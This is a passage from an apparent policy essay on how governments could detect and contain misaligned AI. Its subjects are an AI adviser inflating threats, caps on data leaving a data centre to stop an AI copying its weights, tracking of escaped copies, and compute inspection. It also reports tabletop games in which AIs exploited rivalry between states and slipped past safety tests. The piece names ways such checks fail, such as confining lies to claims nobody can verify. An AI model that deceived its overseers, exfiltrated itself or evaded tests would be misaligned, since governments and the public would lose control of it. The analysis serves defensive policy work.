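A government that suspects its AI adviser of inflating threats needs evidence that the adviser cannot edit. It could require at least one human source or independent measurement for any threat assessment that leads to new weapons, and ask a model from a different company to examine the rest. These checks would cost much less than an arms race. However, they would slow decisions, and officials would be tempted to skip them in a crisis.

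Regular contact between militaries would help officials check what an AI adviser tells them about a rival's forces. Suppose the adviser makes 60 claims a year and one in five is false. If officials pick a quarter of the claims at random and can establish the truth about each, they have a 98 percent chance of catching at least one falsehood that year. They must pick the claims after the adviser has reported, because otherwise it could tell the truth about the ones it expected them to check. It could still confine its lies to claims that nobody can check.

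The memorandum the two governments agreed to in September could be a start, but they have mostly discussed crises, and an adviser can exaggerate for years without causing one. China has also cancelled military dialogues to show displeasure, including several after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. If contact stops whenever relations worsen, a dishonest adviser will face the fewest checks when its warnings are easiest to believe. The Shenzhen agreement on human involvement does not solve this problem either, because an official can make every decision personally and still rely on a false picture of the enemy.

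### Securing weights and watching data centres

An AI that cannot get its weights out of its developer's building has nothing to offer a foreign host. Because the weights are so large, one defence is to limit how much data can leave the data centre each day. The model in Carl Shulman's example takes up 80 terabytes. If equipment outside the model's control let out only 100 gigabytes a day, copying the uncompressed weights would take at least 800 days. The company could still send out more than 15 billion words of English a day, enough to serve many customers. If the model could compress itself to a tenth of its size, copying would take at least 80 days, which is still long enough for an alert company to notice.

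The limit would not stop a spy with four large hard drives. It would also fail if the model helped run the company's security, as Agent-4 does. People and simpler programs would have to enforce the limit instead, and the company would lose some of the speed it gained from using its best model for everything.

If a copy of the AI gets out, governments would want to know where it could run. Chip makers' sales records, electricity use and satellite images help to locate large data centres, and cloud companies could check who is renting them. America's new restrictions on remote access, which are meant to hold back Chinese companies, should already require more of these checks. Tracking would not reveal a small copy running on a few machines.

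Limits on AI development would go further, by keeping companies from building a system able to exploit rivalry between states until people knew how to control it. A country would accept limits only if it could check that its rival was keeping them. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites, ask for a record of the work done on them and repeat random pieces of it. If a forbidden training run consisted of 500 pieces and inspectors repeated 1 percent of all work, they would have a better than 99 percent chance of repeating at least one forbidden piece. This would not work at sites the inspectors did not know about, so they would also need to track chips from the factory.

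### Two tabletop games about a pause

One player has described two of AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises that tested who could bring about such limits. In one, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

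The players attributed this to what each side could expect if the talks failed. The United States could expect to win the race, with some risk of an AI takeover, while China could expect to lose it. China would therefore accept almost any American proposal that gave it a share of the future, but it had nothing to offer an American government that ignored the danger. It could not even win over economic partners such as Brazil, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. During the game, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres, so each month's output from Taiwan's chip factories became a larger share of the remaining chips, which made the factories more important.

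The AIs in the Chinese-led game used every conflict between humans to advance their own aims. The American companies' safety tests missed the misalignment because they mostly checked for blatant misconduct, which these AIs avoided.

Two games are too few to show that only the United States can lead a pause. If each game were a coin flip, this pair of results would still occur a quarter of the time. The players drew the AI's goals from a mixture of aligned and misaligned ones, so those goals may have differed between the two games. The Chinese-led game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, and another participant thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. The player who described the games doubts that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the games.

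The explanation, which is more useful than the score, suggests that a lagging state that wants a pause will struggle to get one from a leader that is content to race. The lagging state might then listen to an AI that promised to end its weakness, though nobody tested that in these games.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

A US-China agreement would not bind the other countries that might host an escaped AI. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate" (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Shared alerts would make it somewhat harder for an AI to hide. But the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China,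 Google and Meta did not sign it.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports. A UN framework could include the smaller states that an escaped AI might approach, so it would be a natural place for states to promise not to host one. The great powers disagree about whether to have such a framework. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

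### Would cooperation help the rival more than it hurts the AI?

Critics of cooperation can point out that safety information often helps developers build better systems. A test that shows how a model escaped also shows which abilities it had and perhaps how it got them. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and some of those methods could help the side that is behind. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Fingerprints and attack records meet that standard better than test methods do. A developer could also disclose that a model had sabotaged its work, but withhold details of the model's training until the rival had found a similar problem.

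A rival might also sign a limit on development and cheat. Inspectors would need to catch only the violations large enough to matter, in time to respond. If a country hid 5 percent of its former computing power at a secret site, it would need about 20 months to do what once took one month, assuming that progress depended only on compute. With a 10 percent chance of discovery each month, inspectors would have an 88 percent chance of finding the site by then. This estimate is optimistic because better methods could let a small site achieve much more, and AI systems are already speeding up the search for them. A long pause would therefore require stricter inspection each year.

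The argument that a clear lead for one state would be safer than any agreement is harder to answer. Bessent calls America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A large enough lead might also leave fewer countries able to run a dangerous system, and let the leader slow down without fear of being overtaken. In the earlier weakest-link calculation, ten capable states, each 98 percent likely to refuse an AI, had an 82 percent chance of all refusing. If an American lead cut their number to four, each would need to be only 95 percent likely to refuse for nearly the same result. But if fear of the United States lowered each state's likelihood of refusing to 90 percent, the chance that all four refused would be 66 percent.

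One country's lead in AI helps only if it does not make the countries that could still host the misaligned AI much more afraid. The leader could reassure them with inspections and a share of the benefits, but it would face less pressure to offer either as its lead grew. It would also be the country most likely to build the misaligned system, and its lead over foreign rivals would not make that system obey.
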